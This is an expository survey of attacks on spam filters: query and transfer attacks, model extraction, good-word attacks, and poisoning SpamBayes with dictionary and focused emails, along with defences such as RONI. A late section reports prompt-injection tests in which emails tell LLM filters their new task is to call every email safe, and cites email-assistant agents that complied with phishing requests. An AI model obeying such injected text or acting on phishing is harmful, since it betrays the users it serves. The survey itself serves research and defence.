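Here eᵢ is a change in feature i alone and h is the size of the change. The naive method takes two queries per feature at every step, or 5,136 queries per step for a detector with the 2,568 features of EMBER2024. Much of the research on query attacks is about reducing that number. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries in all.

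Scores make the toy filter easy to study. The spammer sends "prize, click" on its own, then with each good word separately, and gets back scores of 2.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.1. Subtracting 2.5 from each of the last three scores gives the exact weights of "meeting", "invoice" and "thanks".

If the attacker sees only labels, he learns nothing from the same four messages, because the filter blocks all of them. He has to start from a message closer to the threshold, so he drops "prize" and tests with "click" alone.

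| Query | Words | Score, which he cannot see | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | click | 1.0 | block |
| 2 | click, meeting | −0.6 | deliver |
| 3 | click, invoice | −0.1 | deliver |
| 4 | click, thanks | 0.6 | block |
| 5 | prize, click, meeting, invoice | −0.2 | deliver |

The fifth message is the one he wanted to send, and it succeeded partly by luck. Queries 2 and 3 show only that "meeting" and "invoice" each outweigh "click", and they give no information about the weight of "prize". If that weight had been 2.0, the fifth message would have scored 0.3, and he would have had to continue with "thanks".

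He also began with a list of three plausible words. With a list of 100, the same method takes one query for "click", 100 for the words and at least one for the final message. Trying every pair of words on the full message could take 4,950 queries. Lowd and Meek proved in 2005 that the number of queries stays manageable for linear filters in general.

Published attacks that rely on labels, called decision-based attacks, also look for information near the boundary between the two verdicts, because a small change can alter the verdict only there. The Boundary Attack, which Vassilev and colleagues cite as the first of this type, takes random steps along the boundary and keeps only those that preserve the verdict it needs. Later methods use the verdicts to estimate the boundary's slope, so they need fewer queries.

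### Transfer attacks

If querying the target is impossible, expensive or conspicuous, the attacker can use a transfer attack, in which he trains a surrogate model, prepares his item against it and sends only the finished item to the target. He has full knowledge of the surrogate, so he can use its gradients regardless of how much he knows about the target.

Suppose the spammer trains a surrogate filter on his own mail, in which people often thank each other and rarely send invoices. Its weights are prize +1.4, click +0.9, meeting −1.5, thanks −1.0 and invoice −0.5. The surrogate has the right words but wrongly ranks "thanks" above "invoice". Adding "meeting" and "thanks" lowers the message's score on the surrogate from 2.3 to −0.2, so it passes. The real filter scores the same message 0.5 and blocks it. The spammer needs all three words, which bring the score to −0.7 on the surrogate and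 −0.6 on the real filter. This is another reason to push the score well below the threshold, since the extra margin can make up for the surrogate's errors.

Biggio and colleagues recommend training the surrogate on the target's own verdicts if the attacker can get them, even where they are wrong, because the surrogate should copy the target's errors too. For example, the toy filter delivers a fake bill containing "invoice" and "click". A surrogate trained on the true label would learn to associate "invoice" with spam, while one trained on the filter's verdict would learn to associate it with legitimate mail.

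An item that fools one model may also fool another because models trained for the same task learn partly overlapping decision boundaries, according to several studies that Vassilev and colleagues cite. Demontis and colleagues, whom they also cite, found that transfer depends mainly on how vulnerable the target itself is and how complex the surrogate is.

Suciu and colleagues measured how much less effectively attacks transfer when the attacker's knowledge is incomplete. They attempted the attack on the digit recogniser 100 times in each setting.

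| What the attacker has | Success on his own model | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 80% | 80% |
| 32% of the features missing | 67% | 3% |
| 62% of the features missing | 86% | 7% |
| A network with one hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| A network with narrower layers | 82% | 20% |
| 70% of the training data | 93% | 18% |

With one layer missing, the attacker's own tests show him succeeding nearly every time, when he actually succeeds one time in ten. Even an attacker with 70% of the training data and the right architecture does far worse than one with full knowledge. Suciu and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on the same attack, which had reported success rates above 80%. They attribute the gap to how the earlier attackers generated their training data, which made the surrogate a closer copy of the target.

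Poisoning showed a similar pattern in a reconstruction of Drebin, an Android malware detector with 545,333 features. The attacker wanted the detector to pass one particular malicious app. He contributed up to 425 benign apps (0.5% of the training set) that shared some of its features, and had no control over their labels. With full knowledge, he succeeded in 50% of 1,717 attempts. He still succeeded in 33% when he had to use a different algorithm from the detector's, and in 35% when he did not know the algorithm's settings. When he knew only 60% of the features, the attack succeeded 77% of the time on his surrogate model but 12% of the time on the real detector. With 20% of the features, the success rate on the real detector was 3%.

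Suciu and colleagues conclude that secret features are the most promising of the defences they compared. Their evidence supports this well for attackers who depend on a surrogate model, but the attackers they tested never queried the target. A spammer who tests words on the real filter does not need a complete list of its features, because the filter's verdicts reflect even the features he doesn't know about.

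### Model extraction

An attacker can also use queries to reconstruct the detector itself, which is called model extraction. This gives a black-box attacker nearly the same knowledge as a white-box one. If the toy filter returns scores, a spammer can reconstruct it with five messages of one word each, because each message's score is that word's weight. He can then work out any disguise without sending more test messages that the filter's owner could see.

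An attacker who sees only labels can never recover the exact weights, because doubling all five weights would double every score but leave every verdict the same. The attacker can still recover the filter's behaviour. Five words allow only 32 combinations, so 32 queries are enough to learn the verdict on every possible message.

Real detectors are too large to extract exactly. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Jagielski and colleagues, who showed that exact extraction is impossible and that even building a model with equivalent behaviour is computationally prohibitive in general. But an attacker only needs a copy that is accurate for items similar to his own. Some published methods calculate the weights algebraically from the model's answers to queries, and others use learning algorithms to choose the most informative queries. Still others measure physical traces of the computation, such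 as electromagnetic emissions, instead of using the answers.

The defender can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around both measures. Neither measure helps if the model runs on the attacker's own device. Papernot and colleagues give the example of models that companies compress and install on smartphones, where an attacker may be able to recover the parameters by reverse-engineering the software.

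## Spam filters fooled by added words

The spammer in the toy example had three innocent words to choose from and needed two. Real spam filters of the early 2000s assigned weights to many thousands of words, and spammers could not see the weights. Many spammers added random words from a dictionary. The first studies of this exploratory integrity attack tested whether random words fooled the filters and how much better a spammer could do.

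### Training one filter to beat another

Many of these filters used a method called naive Bayes. In training, the filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. To judge a message, it adds up one number per word:

log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

A word three times as common in legitimate mail as in spam contributes log(1/3), or about −1.1, which is the toy filter's weight for "invoice". Paul Graham, who popularised these filters, argued in 2002 that spammers could not find the right words to add. The words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail are friends' names and job jargon, which differ between recipients.

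John Graham-Cumming tested two attacks on POPFile, a filter that each user trains on their own mail, and presented them at a conference in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the copies got through. In the second, he also added a remote image, called a web bug, to each message so that the spammer would know when someone opened the message. Whenever a message got through, he trained a second Bayesian filter on its added words. After 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past POPFile. Graham-Cumming called this attack effective but impractical in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). In later terminology, it is a black-box query attack with a surrogate model.

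Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2004, used no feedback from the filter and instead tried to choose better words to add. They made 1,000 variants of one short spam message at each of several lengths, adding 10 to 400 words from either a dictionary or a list of common English words. The filter CRM114 caught every variant. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did much worse. With 100 common words added, it classified 943 of the 1,000 variants as legitimate. With 100 dictionary words, it classified none as legitimate but labeled 978 "unsure". Training SpamBayes on the original message reduced the number of common-word variants classified as legitimate from 943 to 735. These results come from a single spam message, and Graham-Cumming also reports the criticism that the test emails had minimal headers, although most such filters rely heavily on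 header information.

POPFile was vulnerable because it counted every repetition of a word separately. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) added the word "one" 1,000 times to a spam message that POPFile had correctly blocked. For this user, "one" was only slightly more typical of legitimate mail than of spam (0.536 against 0.464), so each repetition multiplied the odds that the message was legitimate by about 1.15. A thousand repetitions multiplied them by about 10⁶², and POPFile delivered the message. The attacker needs to know how POPFile counts words, but not the user's weights. Guillion and Graham-Cumming estimated from the word statistics of several long-time users that a common word picked at random would work 50 to 80% of the time. Limiting how often a word counts in one message would stop the attack.

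### The good-word attack

Lowd and Meek worked on a much larger scale in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, with almost 290,000 features. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up weights but sets them jointly to predict the labels as well as possible. Graham's argument about personal vocabulary did not apply because both filters served all users, so any words that worked on one account would work on the others.

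They set both thresholds to give 10% false positives, a rate that is high partly because the volunteers labelled messages inconsistently. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding any list of words whose weights total −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through, and the length of the shortest such list measures how vulnerable the filter is.

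In a passive attack, the spammer gets no feedback. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Common English words worked, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best passive method picked words that are frequent in ordinary text and rare in spam, which the spammer can work out from public collections. With news articles as the ordinary text, the spammer needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 735 against the maximum entropy filter. With old Usenet posts, the figures were 257 and 149, respectively. The better source of words therefore depended on the filter, and a spammer without feedback cannot tell which to use.

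In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages and sees the filter's verdicts. He starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The filter only just blocks this message, so he uses it to test words, as the spammer in the toy example did with "click". He can stop at the first good words he finds or send more tests to identify the strongest ones.

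| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best choice of text | 112 words | 149 words |
| Test messages, first good words found | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Test messages, strongest good words | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, with 31% fewer false negatives. But it was much easier to defeat with test messages, because it gave a few words very large weights. Its strongest indicator of legitimate email had a weight of −0.63, against −0.13 for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek trained it to keep its weights smaller, the attacks needed 60 to 100% more words, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

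Whether 60,000 queries are too many depends on the size of the spam campaign. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries would be reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, but 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

### Retraining and cutting off feedback

Lowd and Meek simulated a spammer who adds words from a list of 1,000 good words until the message passes the filter, giving up after 100. Naive Bayes then blocked 63% or 87% less spam, depending on how the spammer had found the words, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. Frequent retraining was the only effective defence they found. After retraining on 5,000 recent messages, including disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack.

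The spam in this test used the same word lists as the spam in the retraining data, so the result is only weak evidence of how well retraining works against a spammer who looks for new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining also lets the attacker influence the training data. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent POPFile three spam messages full of repeated everyday words. After the user corrected POPFile's mistakes, the filter blocked a legitimate email that contained those words.

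The defender can also try to cut off the spammer's feedback. Graham-Cumming recommended disabling remote images, failed-delivery notices and mail server error messages, and said that this defeats an active attack "trivially". That is too optimistic for public webmail, where a spammer can test messages on his own account. Barreno and colleagues think it is impossible to remove all feedback, though removing some makes the attacker work harder. They suggest that a defender might sometimes send false feedback instead. Adding random errors to the filter's verdicts is less promising. Lowd and Meek point out that the spammer can repeat each test and average the answers, while legitimate users have to live with the errors. None of these measures affects the passive attack with 112 words.

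### Reverse engineering a filter

A list of good words works for many messages but may add more words to a particular one than it needs. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how cheaply an attacker can disguise one chosen message, and called the problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. He knows the features and can submit any message to see the verdict, but he knows neither the weights nor the training data. He also has an ideal message xᵃ, the one that would sell best, and a cost for departing from it:

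a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i. Removing the product's name, for example, would cost more than adding a stray word. He wants the cheapest message that the filter c labels benign:

minimal adversarial cost = min a(x), over all x with c(x) = 0

A family of filters is ACRE-learnable if some method always finds such a message with polynomially many queries. That is, the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the space needed to write down the filter and the two starting messages. Trying every combination of n words would take 2ⁿ queries, which quickly becomes impossible as n grows.

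Linear filters are vulnerable because each feature has the same effect in every message. If features can vary smoothly, the attacker changes a blocked message into one that passes, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. He can get as close to the boundary as he likes by repeatedly halving the last change. He then measures how far he must move each other feature to flip the verdict again, which gives its weight relative to the first. Each measurement takes few queries because every halving doubles the precision. The disguise that takes the least effort changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of effort.

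A filter's weights are harder to work out for words than for continuous features, because a word is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But the attacker does not need the weights. If all word changes are equally undesirable to him, he can start with a message that passes the filter and move it towards his ideal message. At each step he undoes one change from the ideal or replaces two changes with one, provided the result still passes.

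Suppose the toy spammer wants to send "prize, click" and starts from a legitimate message with "meeting", "invoice" and "thanks". He puts "prize" and "click" back in, and the message still passes with a score of −0.6. It also passes without "thanks", with a score of −0.2. The filter blocks it if he then removes either "meeting" or "invoice", and no single change can replace both, so he stops at two added words, which is the minimum.

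This method never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. If a message with fewer than half as many changes could also pass the filter, its most useful change would lower the score more than the two least useful changes in the current message combined. The attacker could then have replaced those two changes with that one, so he would not have stopped.

Lowd and Meek tried an improved version of the attack on the two Hotmail filters, with a dictionary of 23,000 words. The median disguise took 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against the maximum entropy filter, and none took more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. But the median number of queries, or test messages, needed to disguise one email was 261,000 against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With a list of 1,000 common words, these figures fell to 25,000 and 10,000, and the disguises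 became somewhat longer. In 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy, the attack could not begin because changing the words in the body was not enough to change the filter's classification.

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the result to filters for which one of the two classes forms a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The spheres used by the anomaly detector described earlier are convex.

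### A filter that anticipates the spammer

Lowd and Meek developed ACRE partly in response to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which assumes a spammer with complete knowledge. The spammer knows the naive Bayes filter's features and weights, and each side knows the other's costs and gains. For every message the filter would block, the spammer calculates the lowest-cost disguise that would get it through, and uses it if the gain exceeds the cost.

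The defender can make the same calculation. When a message x′ arrives, the new filter considers every spam message x that the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x that the spammer would change into x′

Dalvi and colleagues designed a spam filter that accounts for a spammer's changes. To classify a message x′, it considers every spam message the spammer would have turned into x′, including x′ itself if he would have sent it unchanged. They tested the filter on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before any attack. When the spammer could add up to 20 words, the ordinary filter missed all 481 and the new one missed 93. When he could instead replace up to 20 words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one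 missed 164.

In a further experiment, the spammer and the filter took turns adapting to each other. When the spammer added words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The filter learned to treat the added words as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. Once the filter stopped associating them with spam, the spammer used them again.

The new filter depends on the spammer doing what it predicts. Barreno and colleagues object that if he changes nothing, it misclassifies messages that the ordinary filter classified correctly. Suppose the toy spammer is willing to add two words. His shortest disguise for "prize, click" adds "meeting" and "invoice", so the new filter treats messages with all four words as more suspicious. But no spammer in the model would send "prize, click" undisguised, because the ordinary filter would block it and he is willing to add the two words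 that get it through. The new filter therefore assigns it zero probability of being spam and delivers it. The same reasoning helped legitimate mail in the test with added words, where the new filter had no false positives and the ordinary one had one or two.

Lowd and Meek instead objected that the spammer in this model knows everything about the original filter and responds optimally to it, but does not know that the defender has changed it.

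### Filters built on language models

In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) tested whether adding unrelated words to spam can fool language models, which process words in order and in context. They used GPT-2 and BERT, two small, older models that they had trained further as spam filters. They found 11 good words with a gradient attack on a surrogate, an older type of classifier that only counts words, and then added them to spam from the Enron company's email.

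| Where the words went | Spam missed by GPT-2 | Spam missed by BERT |
|---|---|---|
| No words added | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| At the start | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 32.8% | 34.5% |
| After the third sentence | 10.2% | 13.1% |
| At the end | 5.4% | 2.8% |

Tang and Li attribute the effect of position to the way the models use earlier text to interpret what follows. A simpler possible explanation is that they cut every message to its first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). Text added at the start may have pushed much of the spam out of the model's input, and words added at the end of a long message would never have reached the model.

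The attack is black-box, but the attacker trained his surrogate model on the same email collection used to train the target, and the words he added included "kaminski" and "enrononline". A spammer without access to Enron's email would have had trouble finding these words, as Graham had predicted.

A company can also use a general-purpose model as a filter by giving it written instructions, with no further training. This allows a new kind of attack, prompt injection, in which the email contains text addressed to the model. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. Their attacker controls only the text of the email and sends no test messages. Rewriting 189 phishing emails in polished business English got 4.2% of them past GPT-4o, 12.7% past Claude and none past Grok. They then added six kinds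 of injected text to the same rewritten emails, such as a notice that the model's new task was to call every email safe. The miss rates were then 1.1% for GPT-4o, 2.9% for Claude and 1.6% for Grok. The injected text made the phishing easier for GPT-4o and Claude to catch, perhaps because ordinary emails rarely contain instructions to a spam filter.

In another test, they added one such notice to 1,000 original phishing emails, and the models missed between 1.3% and 12.3%. Those figures include emails the models would have missed without the notice, so they do not measure its effect. Injection may work better where the attacker can hide it from people. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a study of phishing websites, reports that state-of-the-art models were vulnerable to injection.

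All of these attacks aim for false negatives without altering training, so they still belong in the exploratory integrity cell. Injection works differently from adding good words, since a naive Bayes filter just scores an injected instruction as a few more words, but the game does not specify how an item must produce the wrong verdict.

The instructions given to a language model can create a weakness much like a word with too large a weight. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, compared 11 models under 10 system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. GPT-4o-mini let through from under 1% to 97% of phishing emails, depending on the prompt. Some of the best prompts told the model to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain, and the best result was 93.7% of phishing caught with 3.8% false positives. An attacker who knows or guesses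 this rule can register one domain and use it for both. On 73 emails of this type, the prompts that relied on matching domains lost up to half their detection rate. The rule had looked unusually good because the domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate test emails, which is not true of email in general.

Active attacks have also returned, with a language model writing the test messages. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) studied models that act as email assistants and can report a message, archive it, reply to it or click a link. The attacker does not see inside the assistant, but has one model write phishing emails, measures how the assistant responds, and has another model revise the writing instructions, keeping a revision only if the assistant does worse. The emails must be realistic and cannot include text that tries to override the assistant's instructions.

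Six assistants caught every phishing email in a sample from public collections, many of which date from the 2000s. Against emails adapted to the assistants, those based on Qwen, Kimi, Grok and GPT models did much worse, while those based on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did about as well as before. In an evaluation of nine assistants, four caught fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45% of the malicious requests.

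The older taxonomy's category covers only part of the damage here. A filter that misses a phishing email delivers it to a person, who may still ignore it, whereas an assistant that misses one may send the attacker a password. Missing an email and complying with it do not always occur together. The Grok and GPT assistants often failed to recognise the adapted emails but complied with them less often than Qwen and Kimi did, and a count of false negatives would not show that difference.

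## SpamBayes trained on the attacker's email

Attackers can get spam past SpamBayes by adding words to it, and if their email enters the filter's training data, they can also make it block the user's legitimate mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues built two such attacks in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), and Barreno and colleagues used them in 2010 as the main worked example for their taxonomy. Both are causative availability attacks, one indiscriminate and one targeted. SpamBayes had over 700,000 downloads at the time, and BogoFilter and part of SpamAssassin used much the same learning method.

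### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits a message, including its headers, into tokens, which are mostly words. For each token w, it works out what share of the training spam contains w and what share of the legitimate mail, or "ham", contains it:

P(w) = spam share / (spam share + ham share)

A token that occurs only in spam gets 1, and one that occurs only in ham gets 0. This is too confident for rare words, since a word that has occurred in a single spam message would also get 1. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, therefore mixed the result with a neutral guess:

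f(w) = [s·x + N(w)·P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, x is the score for a word the filter has never seen, and s is the weight given to x, measured in messages. Robinson suggested starting with x = 0.5 and s = 1.

To judge a message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the n remaining scores with Fisher's method, a statistical technique for pooling evidence:

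H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln f(w))

S = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

Here χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. H is close to 0 if the message has many words typical of ham, and S is close to 0 if it has many words typical of spam. The final score I is near 0 for ham and near 1 for spam. If a friend forwards a spam message to discuss it, the email may have many words of both kinds, in which case H and S are both close to 0 and I is about 0.5.

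By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if its score I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, people usually agree that the unsure messages are hard to classify. The user still has to look through them, so a filter that is often unsure saves little work. Nelson and colleagues consider ham labelled unsure nearly as bad as a false positive.

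### Why correctly labelled spam does harm

Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers, and that the victim labels all the attacker's messages as spam. The attacker doesn't see the filter's scores or send test messages. His mail only has to reach the training set, which happens automatically if an organisation retrains every week on everything it receives. Checking the labels by hand would not expose him, because his messages really are spam. *SAGE* (2026) calls attacks that leave the labels intact "clean-label" attacks and, for the same reason, describes them as stealthier than attacks that change labels.

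The harm comes from how SpamBayes uses the label. It applies to the message as a whole, but the filter counts it against every word in the message. Suppose an inbox has 500 spam and 500 ham messages, and the attacker adds 10 emails that each contain all three of these words:

| Word | Earlier messages containing it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 100 ham, 5 spam | 0.05 | 0.13 |
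| Lisbon | 2 ham | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| viaduct | none | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The message counts are invented, but the scores follow from the formulas. The score for "meeting" barely changes because 105 earlier messages outweigh the 10 new ones. "Lisbon" goes from a sign of ham to a sign of spam, and "viaduct", which the filter used to ignore, becomes strong evidence of spam. If a colleague writes about a meeting on a viaduct in Lisbon and the email has no other informative words, its score rises from 0.04 to 0.73, and its label changes from ham to unsure.

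Words missing from the attack emails become slightly less suspicious, because they now occur in a smaller share of the spam. In 2006, Graham-Cumming used this effect to get spam past a naive Bayes filter that retrained on its own classifications. He sent it spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word. He needed 341,700 of them to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages through, far more than it takes to raise the scores of chosen words.

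### The dictionary attack

In the dictionary attack, the attacker wants to cause so many false positives that the user turns the filter off and sees the attacker's advertisements. Nelson and colleagues show that the optimal attack email would contain every possible token, including every name and misspelling, because adding a word does not change the scores of the other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Although nobody can write such an email, researchers can simulate its effect.

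One practical variant uses the Aspell English dictionary, which has 98,568 words. The other uses the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The two lists share about 61,000 words.

Barreno and colleagues tested all three variants on the TREC 2005 collection of 92,189 emails, which is based on mail from Enron. They trained SpamBayes on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, of which half were spam and 1% were attack emails.

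| Attack | Ham labelled ham | Ham labelled unsure | Ham labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Aspell words | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Optimal | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The Usenet list does more damage than the longer Aspell list because it includes slang and common misspellings that people use in email. In the 2008 experiments, with 10,000 training messages, 101 emails of Usenet words made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of ham.

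The attacks also raised the share of spam that SpamBayes labelled correctly from 80% to between 98 and 100%. An administrator who looked only at how much spam got through would think the filter had improved.

A weaker version of this attack already existed. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 report in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

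### The focused attack

The focused attack aims to block one particular email. In Nelson and colleagues' example, a dishonest contractor wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. He sends the customer spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. After training on this spam, SpamBayes scores the bid as more likely to be spam. The contractor doesn't need to include a whole dictionary because he only wants to block the bid.

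The attacker is unlikely to know the exact text of the bid, so the experiments vary how much of it he can guess. He guesses each token in the target email correctly with a fixed probability and puts the correct guesses into his own messages. The table gives results for 35 target emails, again with 1% attack mail in inboxes of about 1,000 messages.

| Share of the target guessed | Target labelled ham | Unsure | Spam |
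|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who guesses half the words in the target email can almost always stop SpamBayes from labelling it ham. Guessing more of the words mainly changes the label from unsure to spam, which matters if the user reads unsure messages but never opens the spam folder.

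The attacker knows the same things about the detector in every row, but his knowledge of an email that somebody else has yet to send varies. The terms white-box and black-box describe knowledge of the detector, so they do not cover this difference. Barreno argued in 2008 that an attacker's information affects how well an attack works and even which attacks are possible. For example, someone who knows only that the victim reads English can run a dictionary attack but cannot target the competitor's bid specifically.

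The exact percentages are less certain than the trend. In an earlier test, Nelson and colleagues added 100 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000, with the attacker guessing half the target's tokens. SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time, counting "unsure" as a mistake, compared with 94% in the later test. Attack email made up a larger share of the inbox in the earlier test, so the amount does not explain the lower error rate. Both tests used few targets, 20 and 35 respectively.

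### Rejecting messages that make the filter worse

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which tests each new message before the filter learns from it. The 2010 version works as follows:

1. Take an existing inbox of about 1,000 labelled messages and set aside 50 of them for calibration.
2. From the other 950, draw three pairs of sets, each with 100 messages for training and 100 for a quiz.
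3. For each pair, train SpamBayes once without the new message and once with it, and run both versions on the quiz.
4. Average the change in the number of ham messages classified correctly, and do the same for spam.
5. Repeat this for the 50 calibration messages to find out how much an ordinary message changes the results.
6. Reject the new message if either of its changes is more than three standard deviations below the median for the calibration messages.

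The small training sets make the test more sensitive, since one message has much more influence among 100 others than among 1,000.

RONI rejected every dictionary attack email, whichever word list the email used. Each one changed the results by more than five standard deviations. A dictionary email raises the scores of words in nearly all legitimate mail, so it also makes SpamBayes classify the ham in the quiz less accurately. After RONI removed the attack emails, SpamBayes again labelled 95% of ham correctly.

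RONI caught only 7% of focused attack emails when the attacker guessed 10% of the target's tokens, and 25% when he guessed them all. These emails are meant to get a single future message misclassified, and that message may have little in common with the ones RONI uses to test each email's effect. A better-informed attacker is somewhat easier to catch because his emails contain more words that also occur in other people's mail, but he still usually succeeds. When he knew every token, SpamBayes labelled 21% of the targets ham with RONI and none without it.

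The defence also has drawbacks when there is no attack. It rejected 2.8% of ordinary ham and 3.1% of ordinary spam, and the share of ham that SpamBayes labelled correctly fell from 97% to 95%. The share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate. Training took about a hundred times as long, although Barreno and colleagues had not optimised their program. They also warn that RONI may reject examples of a new type of spam that resembles legitimate mail, so the filter would take longer to learn to recognise it.

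Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the two thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham, so the ham may still score lower than the spam. With thresholds recalculated from the training data, SpamBayes never labelled ham as spam, but it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even with only 1% attack mail.

### Why SpamBayes fails below the Kearns and Li bound

Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* shows that an attacker must control a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples to prevent every learner from guaranteeing an error rate below ε. For an error rate of 10%, that fraction is 9.1%. SpamBayes's error rate was well above 10% when the attacker controlled 1% of its training examples.

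The proof constructs two situations that produce identical training data. For example, invitations might be spam and invoices ham, or the reverse, and the filter has to learn which.

| Examples labelled spam | If invitations are spam | If invoices are spam |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery offers | 90 genuine | 90 genuine |
| Invitations | 10 genuine | 10 from the attacker |
| Invoices | 10 from the attacker | 10 genuine |

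The filter is trained on the same 110 examples in both cases, and the attacker supplied 10 of them (9.1%). He does the same with the examples labelled ham. More data of the same kind would not help distinguish the two cases, so the filter's choice between them is a guess. If the choice is wrong, the filter misses 10% of the spam and blocks 10% of the ham.

The argument applies to a filter that always gives the same verdict on the same message. A filter that instead flipped a coin for every invitation and invoice would be wrong about 5% of the time in both situations. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that random verdicts can halve the worst-case error in general, and gave an algorithm that does so with a reasonable number of examples. No learner can reduce the worst-case error by more than half.

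The bound limits what the best possible learner can achieve, so a particular filter can be unsafe even below 9.1%. Kearns and Li's attacker is also much more powerful than the SpamBayes attacker, since he can mislabel examples, knows the learner's internal state and has unlimited computing power. The weaker attacker still succeeds below 9.1% because of how SpamBayes learns.

Kearns and Li also proved that, given enough examples, a rule that makes close to the fewest possible mistakes on the training data will have an error rate below ε if the attacker's share of that data is less than ε/4. For an error rate of 10%, the limit is 2.5%, so such a learner could withstand 1% attack mail. It can treat ten attack emails in a thousand as ten mistakes and keep a rule that suits the other 990. SpamBayes counts words separately instead of searching for a rule with few mistakes, and a single attack email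 can change 90,000 of those counts.

This guarantee would be hard to use in a real spam filter. It assumes that some available rule classifies all the honest mail correctly, and finding a rule with nearly the fewest mistakes may take an impractical amount of computation.

The attack is also larger than its share of messages suggests. When Usenet attack emails made up 2% of the messages, Nelson and colleagues note, they contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learns from each message. The 2004 report, which Mason co-wrote, described very similar attacks, and he said he had not seen spammers use them in the four years since.

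### Recent work on poisoned text classifiers

Researchers still use spam filters to test poisoning attacks. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) includes a collection of 4,601 emails among its eight datasets. The attacker in this paper increases the training data by 5% to 20%, far more than the 1% in the SpamBayes experiments. The attacker chooses feature values between 0 and 1, and in practice would still have to write emails that produce them.

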